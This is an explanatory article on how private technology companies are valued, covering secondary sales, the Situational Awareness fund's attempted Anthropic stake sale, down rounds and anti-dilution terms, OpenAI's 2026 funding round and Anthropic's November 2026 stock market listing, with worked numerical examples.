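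Anthropic (2026) bans SPVs from owning its stock and treats every transfer without board approval as void. The newsletter OnlyCFO notes that this is harsher than "voidable", since a voidable sale stands until one side cancels it, while a void sale never took place and leaves the buyer owning nothing, even if they signed a contract and paid. The restrictions may not bind every shareholder, because under Delaware law a restriction added after someone acquires shares applies to that holder only if they agree to it. Axios expected little enforcement because legal fights could delay Anthropic's listing.

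With so few possible buyers and sellers, a secondary price can be too low. An employee who needs cash for a house may accept the only offer, and buyers worry that an insider who wants to sell knows something bad. Common shares can also sell at a discount when the company hasn't lost value. In Gornall and Strebulaev's study, a common share was worth on average 36% less than the newest preferred share on the day of the round, so a common share selling at that discount may be fairly priced.

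This helps to interpret the 59.1% discount that Dina reported for companies that last raised money in 2021. If every sale involved common shares, the share class could explain a 36% discount, but the remaining price would still have to fall by another 36% to reach the reported level. The figure also leaves out companies that did well enough to raise money again after 2021. It therefore overstates the fall in value across everything investors bought that year, but it is more relevant to the stakes that funds still carry at 2021 prices.

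A secondary price can just as easily be too high. Pessimists can't short the shares, and when the company blocks most sales, a few eager buyers compete for the small number on offer. High minimum investments restrict access further. Garfinkle (2026) reports that in September 2026 a buyer needed at least $25 million to invest in Anthropic but only $500,000 to $1 million to invest in OpenAI. One buyer told her that Anthropic felt overpriced and OpenAI underpriced.

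But a quote far above the last round can be close to the price of the next one. TodayOnChain's *Anthropic warns unauthorized stock sales are void* reported that in May 2026 unofficial tokens tied to Anthropic implied a valuation of more than $1 trillion. The company's previous round had valued it at $380 billion, and the round later that month valued it at $965 billion.

### The Situational Awareness sale

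In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness, a large holder of Anthropic shares, suddenly needed cash. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had built the fund to about $45 billion with bets on memory chip makers and data centre companies. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. With that much borrowing, a 10% fall in the value of its holdings would cost it at least 40% of its capital.

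Chip shares then had their worst month since 2002. The fund's lenders demanded more collateral, so it sold shares, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders worked out what it owned and bet against those shares.

On Wednesday 29 July the fund tried to sell part of its Anthropic stake overnight. It couldn't hold an open auction because Anthropic has to approve transfers, so it approached only firms that already owned Anthropic stock, including the venture firms Sequoia and Greenoaks, Michael Dell's family office and the investment firm XN. The fund offered a 20% discount and gave the firms 12 hours (Dina, 2026, *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount*).

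David Mann, whose family office also owned Anthropic shares, got a call about the stake that afternoon. He immediately concluded from the call that Aschenbrenner "was being forced to sell", since few people would otherwise rush to sell such shares before a listing.

The sale never happened, despite the title of Dina's article. A group led by Greenoaks worked through the night, and Anthropic approved the transfer, which the parties planned to complete at 8 the next morning. The Chinese journalist 赵 gives these details in *AI股神”崩盘记*, which, like Dina's article, retells a Wall Street Journal investigation. Meanwhile, the fund was negotiating with two other hedge funds, Citadel and Millennium, without telling the bidders for the Anthropic stake. Citadel agreed to buy most of the fund's listed shares, and they signed the deal about 20 minutes before the stock market opened. Some of the Anthropic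 bidders were furious. Hedgeweek confirms in *Situational Awareness explored private asset sales before striking Citadel portfolio deal* that the talks over private stakes led to no transaction.

The fund lost 67%, or roughly $30 billion, in July and kept its Anthropic shares. Roytburg puts the stake on offer at $3.5 billion, while 赵 puts it at about $5 billion and the discount at 10%. If the discount applied to Anthropic's $965 billion round, the offer valued the company at about $869 billion with a 10% discount, or $772 billion with a 20% discount.

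Neither figure is a reliable measure of Anthropic's value that night. Citadel bought even publicly traded shares at more than 10% below market value, so much of the Anthropic discount probably reflected the need to sell quickly. Fair value also assumes an orderly sale, and a 12-hour sale by a fund close to collapse is hardly orderly. Even if the deal had closed, other holders could have argued against changing their marks.

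The episode is better evidence that private stakes are hard to sell quickly. The fund was offering at most about half a percent of Anthropic, one of the most sought-after companies in the world, and could still approach only a handful of buyers.

### Do slow marks filter out noise?

Some investors defend slow marks by arguing that the stock market overreacts. If listed software shares fall by 30% in the spring and recover by the autumn, a venture fund that left its marks alone has reported its companies' value more sensibly than one that cut its marks and then restored them. The fund's investors couldn't have sold in the spring anyway, and steady marks may have stopped them from abandoning a good strategy in a panic.

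The argument that managers are ignoring noise has some merit, especially for funds that nobody can leave early. But in the mutual fund study, marks did reflect most of the market's moves one or two quarters late, which should not happen if managers were simply ignoring noise. The marks moved a total of 1.25% for each 1% market move, somewhat less than the 1.47% to 1.85% that other research has found for venture capital. Managers may therefore filter out a little noise, but most of what they leave out at first seems to be news.

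The defence also requires managers to be as slow to raise marks as to cut them. A fund that accepts every higher price from a new round but dismisses a fall in listed shares as noise is using evidence selectively. Exits offer a rough check on private marks. EconoTimes' *Most Unicorn Exit Valuations Were Below Latest Private Financing Valuations* reports that 10 of the 15 unicorns that exited in the third quarter of 2026 did so below their last private valuation. However, 15 is a small number of companies, EconoTimes doesn't name the source of its data, and some holders may have cut their marks before the exit.

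In September 2026, The Information's *Wall Street and Silicon Valley Split Over AI’s Price Tag* reported that stock market nervousness had delayed several medium-sized listings. By October the gap in sentiment between public and private investors "could not be wider", according to The Information's *The Party Is Still Going Strong for Private Tech*. That article cited a sell-off in chip shares and soaring yields on the bonds of CoreWeave, a data centre company, which meant that lenders saw the company as riskier.

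If the relationship from 2010–18 still holds, a 20% fall in the stock market would lower private marks by about 6% in the same quarter and by about 25% after two more quarters. Steady private marks in October are therefore weak evidence that private companies were unaffected by the fall.

Stale marks can't explain the whole gap, because some investors were still putting in new money at high prices in the third quarter's very large rounds. They may have known more than stock market investors, or they may have been the most optimistic buyers left. But the marks of companies that raised nothing in those months still rested on deals from before the sell-off.

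## What happens when a company needs money again

Airtable had enough cash to go without a new funding round from 2021 until its sale in 2026. Most fast-growing companies can't wait that long, because they spend more than they earn. When their cash runs low, they have to accept whatever price investors offer, even if it would take three more years to show that their growth plan works.

### Runway

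A company's runway is the time until its money runs out:

Runway in months = cash ÷ monthly burn

Burn is what a company spends each month minus what it collects from customers. After its disappointing year, the company in the earlier example has revenue of $320 million, or about $27 million a month. If it spends $52 million a month, it burns $25 million. With $600 million in the bank, it has a runway of 24 months.

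In practice the company has less time than that. A large round can take six months to arrange, and a buyer who sees that the company has only three months of cash left can largely set the price. The company should probably start raising money when it has a year of cash left, which gives it 12 months to improve its results, whereas the investors who valued it at $10 billion were counting on five years of growth.

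Burn rarely stays constant, either. If it rises by 5% a month because the company hires ahead of its sales, the $600 million lasts only 16 months. Cutting spending by a fifth would extend the runway to 41 months, but the cuts would probably fall on the sales staff and new products that were supposed to produce the growth.

Whether a company has to raise money at low prices therefore depends partly on luck. If two identical companies each need $500 million, one may raise it a month before the market falls while the other plans to raise it a month after. The first can wait for prices to recover, but the second has to sell shares while prices are low.

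### When investors fear that others will stay away

Investors in such a company also have to guess whether anyone will fund it next time. In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use "financing risk" to mean the danger that later investors won't, even though the business is still sound. In their model, this fear can be rational and self-fulfilling. Each investor stays away because the others might, so a whole sector can lose its funding without any bad news about its companies.

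Two hypothetical companies each need $100 million now and another $100 million in a year. By then investors will know whether each company's product works, and they can withhold the second $100 million if it doesn't. The safer company has an even chance of success, which would make it worth $600 million. The bolder one has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $1.6 billion. Either company is worth nothing without the second payment. The table shows the average profit for all investors combined, ignoring interest.

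| How investors pay | Safer company | Bolder company |
|---|---|---|
| In two stages, and the second is certain to come if the product works | +$150 million | +$50 million |
| In two stages, with a 60% chance that the second comes | +$50 million | −$10 million |
| In two stages, with a 30% chance that the second comes | −$25 million | −$55 million |
| All $200 million at the start | +$100 million | −$40 million |

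Investors can remove the risk by providing all the money at the start, and the safer company is still worth funding on those terms. But they then lose the second $100 million whenever the product fails, which happens nine times out of ten for the bolder company. That company can therefore raise money only in stages, and only if investors are at least two-thirds sure that others will fund the next stage. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf likewise find that financing risk does the most harm to companies whose value lies in the option to stop or continue, and that some very new technologies may need a hot market to get started. That would help explain their other finding, that companies funded in booms fail more often but produce more of the biggest successes.

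A single rich fund could end the standoff by paying for the second stage itself, and it would make a large profit. So the fear that others won't invest should last only where rounds are too big for one fund or where more rounds must follow. Both are true of the largest AI companies. But the theory is hard to test on any one of them, because investors who doubt the business and investors who only doubt that others will invest both decline to fund it.

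### A down round, step by step

Suppose the company has 100 million shares and most recently sold shares at $100 each. It now needs $500 million, and the best offer is $40 a share. That is close to the price calculated earlier for a company whose expected growth and exit multiple had both dropped. A sale at this lower price is called a down round, and it values the existing shares at $4 billion.

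At $40 a share, the company has to issue 12.5 million new shares, compared with 5 million at the old price. A founder with 18 million shares goes from owning 18% of the company to 16%, rather than the 17.1% they would have kept at the old price. Most of the founder's loss comes from the lower share price, which cuts the value of their stake from $1.8 billion to $720 million.

The investors who paid $100 usually have an anti-dilution clause, which shifts some of their loss to the other owners. Each of their preferred shares originally converts into one common share. The clause lowers the conversion price, so that each preferred share converts into more than one. Most contracts use a weighted average:

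CP2 = CP1 × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

CP1 and CP2 are the conversion prices before and after the round. A is the number of shares before the round, B is the number of shares the new money would have bought at the old conversion price, and C is the number the company actually issues. The new conversion price is $100 × (100 + 5) ÷ (100 + 12.5), or $93.33, so each preferred share converts into 1.07 common shares.

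A full ratchet is much harsher because it lowers the conversion price all the way to the new price, however few shares the company sells. At a new price of $40, each preferred share converts into 2.5 common shares.

The table assumes that the last round's investors hold 10 million shares and that earlier investors paid less than $40, so their own clauses don't apply.

| Owner | Before the round | After, no clause | After, weighted average | After, full ratchet |
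|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 18% | 16.0% | 15.9% | 14.1% |
| Investors who paid $100 | 10% | 8.9% | 9.5% | 19.6% |
| All other existing owners | 72% | 64.0% | 63.6% | 56.5% |
| New investors | | 11.1% | 11.0% | 9.8% |

The weighted-average clause hardly helps the investors who paid $100. At the new price, their $1 billion of stock is worth $429 million, compared with $400 million without it. The clause would help them more in a bigger round. If the company raised $2 billion at $40, for example, their conversion price would drop to $80. A full ratchet restores the whole $1 billion by diluting the other shareholders.

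The ratchet also raises the headline valuation from $4.5 billion to $5.1 billion, because there are more shares to multiply by $40. A careful new investor won't accept the higher figure. If it thinks the company is worth $4.5 billion including the new cash, it will want 11.1% for its $500 million despite the ratchet, so the share price has to fall to $33.33. The founder then owns 13.3%. New investors therefore often insist that the old ones give up a ratchet before the deal goes ahead.

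### Pay-to-play and worthless options

New investors may also want proof that the old ones still believe in the company. Under a pay-to-play term, existing investors must buy their proportionate share of the new round or lose some of their rights. The investors who paid $100 own 10% of the company, so they would have to invest $50 million. If they refuse, the company converts their preferred shares into common shares, and they lose the anti-dilution clause and their liquidation preference. Some versions give them only one common share for every ten preferred.

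The term counters financing risk because no investor can count on the others to rescue the company. It is hard on a nine-year-old fund that has already invested all its money, because the fund can't buy in even if it thinks the new price is a bargain.

Employees have no such clauses to protect them. When the headline price was $100, someone with options to buy common shares at $60 seemed to have a gain of $40 a share. Now that investors pay $40 for preferred shares, exercising those options would lose money. The employees with the best offers elsewhere are the most likely to leave, and a rival can give them new options with a low exercise price. The company can lower the exercise price of the old options or grant more, but 5 million extra options would dilute everyone else by about 4%. If the engineers leave anyway, growth slows and the next round will be priced even lower.

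### Ways to avoid a visible cut

Companies and their investors try to keep the share price from falling. Ojjeh (2026), in *The Myth of Down Rounds*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, blames the way funds earn their fees. A manager collects roughly 2% of the fund's size each year and attracts money for the next fund by showing paper gains, which rise whenever a company raises money at a higher price. Cash returns take much longer, and funds raised in 2021 had returned five cents on the dollar after five years.

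A down round gives new investors a cheaper share, gives new recruits options they may profit from, and keeps the company in business, so Ojjeh goes too far in concluding that "a down round benefits no one". But the people who decide whether to hold the round are mostly founders and existing investors, and they lose by it.

The simplest way to keep the price up is to raise less, because a small round needs only the most optimistic buyers. But if the company in the example raised $150 million instead of $500 million, the money would last six months.

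Existing investors can also make a bridge loan, which doesn't set a share price. The loan usually converts into shares at the next round, at a discount. If the discount is 20% and the next round's price is $40, a $100 million loan becomes 3.1 million shares at $32 each. The loan gives the company four more months of cash. If no round follows, the lenders have a claim ahead of the shareholders.

Ojjeh's main complaint is about tranched rounds, in which a company sells the same class of shares at two or more prices. The lead investor buys most of its stake at a low price and latecomers pay a higher one, which the company can then announce. Suppose a lead investor puts in $400 million at $60 a share and others put in $100 million at $100. The average price is about $65, which would value the company at $7 billion, but the company can report a valuation of nearly $10.8 billion, so readers of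 the announcement would see no cut.

"Tranche" can also mean an instalment. Investors may agree on one price but pay in stages, with some payments due only if the company reaches a target. This lets investors stop funding the company partway through, and it means a company can announce far more money than it has received.

Some companies offer new investors stronger protections instead of a lower price, and others sell themselves, as Airtable did. A sale means the company no longer needs to raise further rounds, but it also makes the fall in value final.

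### How common down rounds are

These alternatives make down rounds a poor measure of how many companies have lost value. Carta, which keeps share registers for private companies, counted roughly a fifth of new rounds as down rounds in the weak market of 2023 and early 2024. In the mutual fund study's sample from the boom years, the figure was six out of 96. The samples differ, so the comparison shows only roughly how much the rate changes between good and bad years.

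Even a fifth probably understates the share of companies that have lost value, because the down-round rate counts only companies that raise money. In the earlier example, half of the 100 companies lost value, but only five of the 45 new rounds, or 11%, were down rounds. Unicorns that have raised nothing for years don't appear in the rate. A falling down-round rate can mean that companies are recovering, or that the weak ones have stopped trying to raise money or have closed.

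### OpenAI's two rounds in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI found that investors wanted less of its stock than it hoped to sell, but it still avoided a down round. In February of that year, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) had announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. By the end of March the total had reached $122 billion, and OpenAI (2026) gave the post-money valuation as $852 billion, which is the pre-money valuation plus the new investment.

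Investors had promised much of that money but not yet paid it. Amazon would invest $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Nvidia and SoftBank had each paid a final instalment of $10 billion by the start of October, according to IT之家's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026), which cites The Information. The same article counts Amazon's $50 billion as fully paid. OpenAI hadn't gone public, so presumably it had reached the milestone or Amazon had waived the condition.

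OpenAI was therefore not about to run out of cash when it started talking to investors again. But The Information put OpenAI's 2026 cash burn at about $45 billion, or $3.75 billion a month. At that rate, $30 billion of new money would last only eight months.

Investors approached OpenAI first and proposed a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it should get at least $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). One person familiar with the talks said the money could let OpenAI delay its stock market listing by one or two quarters. The reported terms then changed several times.

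| Date of report | Valuation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 15–16 September | $1.2 trillion offered, at least $1.5 trillion wanted | not yet set |
| 29 September | about $1.4 trillion | $30 billion or more |
| 23 October | $1.25 trillion | $30 billion |
| 30 October | $1.25 trillion | about $20 billion |
| 6 November | $1.25 trillion | $11 billion received |
| 12 November | $1.25 trillion | $15 billion raised |
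| 1 December | $1.25 trillion | about $11 billion secured, round still open |

OpenAI's September valuation of $1.4 trillion excluded the new money it was raising (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March*). OpenAI lowered the valuation after investors pushed back, in a week when American technology stocks lost more than $1 trillion in a single day (Young, 2026, *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback*). A week later, as AI shares kept falling, some investors reduced their commitments, and OpenAI also cut the size of the round (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

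Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, disputes part of this story. In a television interview on 6 November, she confirmed the $1.25 trillion pre-money valuation but said the higher figure began with a media report and never came from OpenAI (Ehsan, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). Two investors told Reuters that the company had first sought $1.5 trillion (Reuters, *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026), and the Financial Times, citing six people, later reported a target of at least $1.4 trillion. Her denial is hard to accept in full because so many sources contradict it, although bankers or investors may have suggested the number without a formal request from OpenAI. The final price was slightly higher than the investors' opening offer.

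The new pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion was also well above the price in March. A company's old post-money valuation covers the same shares as its next pre-money valuation, apart from any issued in between. The rise from March's $852 billion was therefore about 47%. Ehsan calls this approximate because it seemed unclear whether the March figure was pre-money or post-money, but OpenAI's announcement says it was post-money. The main uncertainty is how many shares OpenAI has issued since then. If it issued 3% more to employees and to the owners of companies it bought, the share price rose by about 42%. Comparing $1.25 trillion with February's $730 billion would wrongly count the $122 billion of new cash as a gain in value.

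The spring investors had a large paper gain after seven months, and the "cut" was from the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI had reportedly asked for. Weak demand was clearer in the amount raised. The valuation ended up 11% below the reported request, while the $11 billion that arrived by 6 November was 63% below the $30 billion sought. A company that doesn't need the full sum at once can hold its price and sell fewer shares.

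A price that holds in this way is weaker evidence of what the company is worth. Investors agreed to buy about 14% of OpenAI in March, but the November valuation was based on the sale of less than 1%.

At least two of the buyers may also have had reasons to pay more than other investors would. One, SoftBank, already owned about 13% of OpenAI. A 47% rise adds roughly $50 billion to the value of a stake that size, several times the whole $11 billion. The other named buyer, Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX, belonged to a group of Emirati investors whose deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. Neither fact proves that they overpaid. Coatue, Founders Fund, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz planned to invest at the same price. If they went ahead, their participation would be better evidence for that price.

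The amount raised by December is uncertain. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) took its $15 billion figure from a social media post that cited CNBC. Nearly three weeks later, the Financial Times still put the secured money at about $11 billion, according to Faisal's summary in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). The later report had better sources, so $11 billion seems the safer number. OpenAI had not announced a final close by early December and had given investors more time to commit.

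One financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) lists their complaints as how fast OpenAI spends and how hard it is to see its true finances. OpenAI pointed to its fast growth in the third quarter. Some of the reluctance may come from financing risk rather than doubt about the business. A fund that expects OpenAI to need far more than $20 billion has to consider who will supply the rest and at what price.

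OpenAI will probably raise its next large sum on the stock market, where it plans to list in the first half of 2027. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improves. If it listed at $1.1 trillion, ignoring any new shares, investors who bought in November would be down 12%, while those who bought in March would still be up 29%.

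## How a stock market listing tests a private price

Anthropic's investors learned in November 2026 what the stock market would pay for their shares, while OpenAI's may have to wait until 2027. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, six months after a private round at $965 billion. The shares fell below the listing price within a week and were at a record high ten days after that. A listing brings in more information and many more buyers than a private round, but it still values the whole company by the price of a small part of its stock.

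### What changes when a company lists

In a private round, only invited investors see the company's accounts. To list in the United States, a company has to publish a prospectus with its finances, main commitments and risks. Auditors check the annual accounts, but often not the latest quarters. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic's figures for the nine months to September were unaudited.

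Investment banks acting as underwriters then collect orders from large investors, publish a price range and settle the final price with the company the evening before trading starts. The listing price is therefore still negotiated. The first market price comes the next day and can be very different.

Preferred shares usually convert into common shares when a company lists, so the share price no longer includes the value of special protections. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its two main share classes, A and N, have the same economic rights, but Class N has no vote. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so an investor who thinks the shares are cheap because of how Anthropic is run can't buy the company and run it differently.

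A listing also lets pessimists sell short, though few shares are available to borrow at first. Anthropic's offering made up about 8.5% of its outstanding shares. Lock-ups keep most other holders from selling, as they did after the internet listings of the late 1990s. Anthropic's lock-up lets some employees and insiders sell part of their holdings from the first day and releases more shares around earnings announcements, according to CP24's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026). This spreads out the selling, so its effect will be harder to spot than a drop around a single date.

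Underwriters are one of two kinds of buyers who trade for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. They usually sell about 15% more shares than the planned offering. If the price falls, they buy those shares back in the market, which supports the price. If the price rises, they instead use an option to buy them from the company at the listing price. Anthropic's underwriters used the whole option, for 147 million shares, so they no longer had this reason to buy in the market when the price dropped a few days later.

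The second group is index funds, which must buy a company's shares when it joins the index they track, whatever the price. The index provider MSCI added Anthropic at the close on 30 November. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). When so few shares trade, purchases that large can move the price a long way.

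### Anthropic's route to $83 a share

Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H round in May 2026. By July, secondary trades implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion, up 550% in a year, but brokers found almost nobody willing to sell (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*). Over the summer, investors expected the company to list at about $2 trillion.

In October, Anthropic told prospective investors that its growth had slowed in the third quarter. Some were disappointed and began to consider a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion* (2026). This was well below the $2 trillion expected earlier, but nobody had paid that price, so no shareholder lost money on the drop.

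In November, Anthropic marketed its shares at $70 to $78. Orders reached nearly seven times the number on offer, and on 18 November it set the price at $83, as Dina (2026) describes in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. Orders like these exaggerate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more than they want. Still, Anthropic raised both the price and the number of shares even though the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index had fallen 13% since early October.

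Including the underwriters' option, investors bought 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven business partners bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price. Together, they bought about 8% of the company, counting all potential shares. Investors in the May round had bought 6.7%, so the listing price was based on the sale of only a slightly larger stake than the private price was.

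### Why reports gave different valuations

*Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reported a valuation of over $1.3 trillion for Anthropic on the first day of trading, with shares at about $97. The day before, other outlets had reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share. The later valuation was lower despite the higher share price because the reports were based on different sets of shares.

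Except in the last row, the table uses share counts from the 10 November prospectus, as listed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). The last row is calculated backwards from the $1.49 trillion that the Financial Times reported. Anthropic later enlarged the offering, which adds about 2% to the first two counts.

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 | Value at $97 |
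|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the listing | 13.1 billion | $1.09 trillion | $1.27 trillion |
| Plus employees' options and stock awards | 15.9 billion | $1.32 trillion | $1.55 trillion |
| Fully diluted, as newspapers reported it | about 18 billion | $1.49 trillion | $1.74 trillion |

The fully diluted figure also includes other securities that could become shares, as Singh explains in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* It slightly overstates the company's value, because employees have to pay to exercise their options. But it is the fairest figure to compare with the $965 billion from May, since private headline valuations also count potential shares. Comparing $965 billion with the $1.09 trillion for outstanding shares would wrongly suggest that the price barely rose.

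The share price avoids this problem, but it must be adjusted for an apparent stock split. Forge Global's *Anthropic stock* page gives the main May price as $589.01. At that price, $965 billion corresponds to 1.64 billion shares, about a tenth of the number that existed just before the listing. Anthropic therefore seems to have split each share into ten, which leaves every owner's stake unchanged. After that adjustment, the May price was about $59, and the listing price was 41% higher. The headline valuation rose more, by 54%, mostly because it includes the new investors' cash.

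The next table makes all the prices comparable. The valuations from November onwards are based on 18 billion shares, and the July share price is based on the assumption that brokers used the May round's share count.

| Date in 2026 | Kind of price | Per share | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Private round | about $59 | $965 billion |
| July | Secondary quote | about $73 | $1.2 trillion |
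| 18 November | Listing price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| 19 November | First-day close | about $97 | $1.7 trillion |
| Week of 23 November | Lowest price | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion |
| 30 November | Close | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion |
| 4 December | Record high | $124.17 | $2.2 trillion |

The low and the 30 November close come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The price reached its record in the first minutes of trading on 4 December and had dropped to $114.44 by 9:47 that morning, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

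An investor who bought at the first trade was down 34% at the low and up about 3% at that last price. One who got shares at $83 was up 38%, and one who bought in May had nearly doubled their money. Whether the listing succeeded therefore depends on which price you start from.

### An $80.7 billion loss from a rising valuation

The prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, but the loss from running the business was only $693 million. About $72.4 billion of the net loss, or 90%, came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). Most of the rest also arose outside the operating business.

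A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through a note that converts into 10 million shares, each worth $100 at the time. If the share price rises to $300, the lender can claim $3 billion of stock. A company that carries the note at fair value then has to record a debt of $3 billion and a loss of $2 billion, although it has paid nothing. If the share price then fell to $150, the recorded debt would shrink to $1.5 billion and the company would report a gain of $1.5 billion.

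Anthropic's reported losses grew because investors thought the company was worth more. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year, and that the convertible notes had in effect already converted.

The charge does reflect a real cost to the other shareholders, who in the example give up $3 billion of stock for $1 billion in cash. But they bear that cost through dilution, which a fully diluted share count should already include. An investor who marks the company down for the loss and also counts the extra shares subtracts that cost twice.

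The same charge caused most of Anthropic's $42 billion net loss in 2025. The operating loss that year was about $8.1 billion, so expenses did exceed revenue, but by far less than the $42 billion that Tangermann cites as evidence that they "vastly outweigh" it. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $23 billion of that came in the third quarter, when the operating loss was only $567 million.

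### The suppliers' $26 billion

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) lists the seven partners as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. They bought 313 million non-voting Class N shares at $83 each. All seven supply chips or computing power, or make parts for companies that do, so they may gain from Anthropic's spending as well as its profits. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud alone.

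Investors that also sell to Anthropic have a reason to overpay for its shares, but the partners paid the same price as investors who put in $93.5 billion and mostly sell nothing to the company. The partners' Class N shares have no votes, but this did not create a hidden discount or premium, because the founders' control makes an ordinary vote worth little and Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an outsider.

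The partners may still have helped the price by reducing how many shares others had to buy. Without them, Anthropic would have had to sell 28% more stock to the public to raise the same sum. Judging by the orders, it could probably have done so at or near $83 a share, but nobody can be sure, since some of those investors may have ordered partly because the partners had committed. On 4 December, at $114.44 a share, the partners' stake was worth about $35.8 billion.

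### How other companies' listings compare

SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $1.77 trillion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives its earlier private valuations as $800 billion in 2025 and $1.25 trillion after it merged with the AI company xAI in February. That increase includes the value of xAI, so it overstates how much more investors would pay for the original business. The listing valuation was 42% above the $1.25 trillion valuation, or about 36% if the $1.77 trillion includes the $75 billion that SpaceX raised. The shares fell below the listing price about a month later.

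CoreWeave and Figma both listed in 2025, but only Figma's shares closed their first day above the listing price. CoreWeave sold shares at $40 in March, below the range it had marketed, and they closed the first day at $40. At that price, the company was worth about $23 billion, roughly the same as in a private share sale the previous autumn. Figma, which makes design software, listed in July at $33 a share and closed its first day at $115.50. At the listing price, it was worth about $19 billion, up from $12.5 billion in a 2024 share sale.

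The first-day results were a poor guide to later performance. CoreWeave's shares more than quadrupled by June, while Figma's lost most of their first-day gain by late November. Facebook fell below its listing price on its second trading day in 2012 and later became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

Famous listings are also a biased sample, because companies tend to list when investors want their shares. The broader record for the third quarter of 2026 is worse. EconoTimes counted 15 unicorn exits, 10 of which were below the last private valuation. Even if those 15 were a random sample, the true share of exits below the last private valuation could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 90%.

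A company can exit below its headline valuation even if its business didn't get worse, because share terms may have inflated that figure. But matching the last valuation is an easy test for the investors. Someone who wanted 25% a year and waited two years needed a 56% gain, so some of the five companies that passed may have disappointed their investors too.

### What two weeks of trading can show

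The listing is good evidence that the May price did not depend on a few unusually optimistic buyers. After Anthropic published its accounts, a much larger group of investors paid 41% more per share. Even the lowest price in the following weeks was about 25% above the May price. That low was roughly equal to the July quote, which had looked unreliable because almost nobody was selling. Anthropic's revenue also grew between May and November, which explains some of the gain.

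But public investors can make the same mistake as private ones, and the small supply of shares still gives optimists more influence over the price. The daily prices also moved too much to give a precise value. Between the low and the 4 December record, Anthropic's fully diluted value rose by about $900 billion, nearly as much as its entire valuation in May. Its prospects can't have changed that much in under two weeks.

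Some of the movement came from the wider market. The fall below $83 followed a sell-off that had taken the S&P 500 at least 10% below its peak, in the weeks when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and then returned. Index funds probably explain part of the rebound. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day MSCI's change took effect, although investors had known about the change for days. A further rise of about 14% by 3 December is harder to attribute to MSCI, though traders may have been buying ahead of Anthropic's entry into the Nasdaq-100, which is due on 21 December according to 第一财经's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026).

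The shares have not traded long enough to show reliably whether the listing was overpriced or underpriced. When they first dipped below $83, the fund manager Peter Andersen told Reuters that the listing "probably came in overpriced" and that "real price discovery" had begun. Ten days later the price was up to 50% higher, which by his reasoning would mean the listing had been far too cheap.

A rough calculation shows how little investors can learn from 11 trading days. Suppose the shares have a volatility of 80% a year, which is probably too low for these weeks. Chance alone would typically move the price by about 17% in either direction over those 11 days. The difference between a share that will return 25% a year and one that will return nothing is only about 1% over the same period. At that volatility, investors would need some 40 years of returns to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

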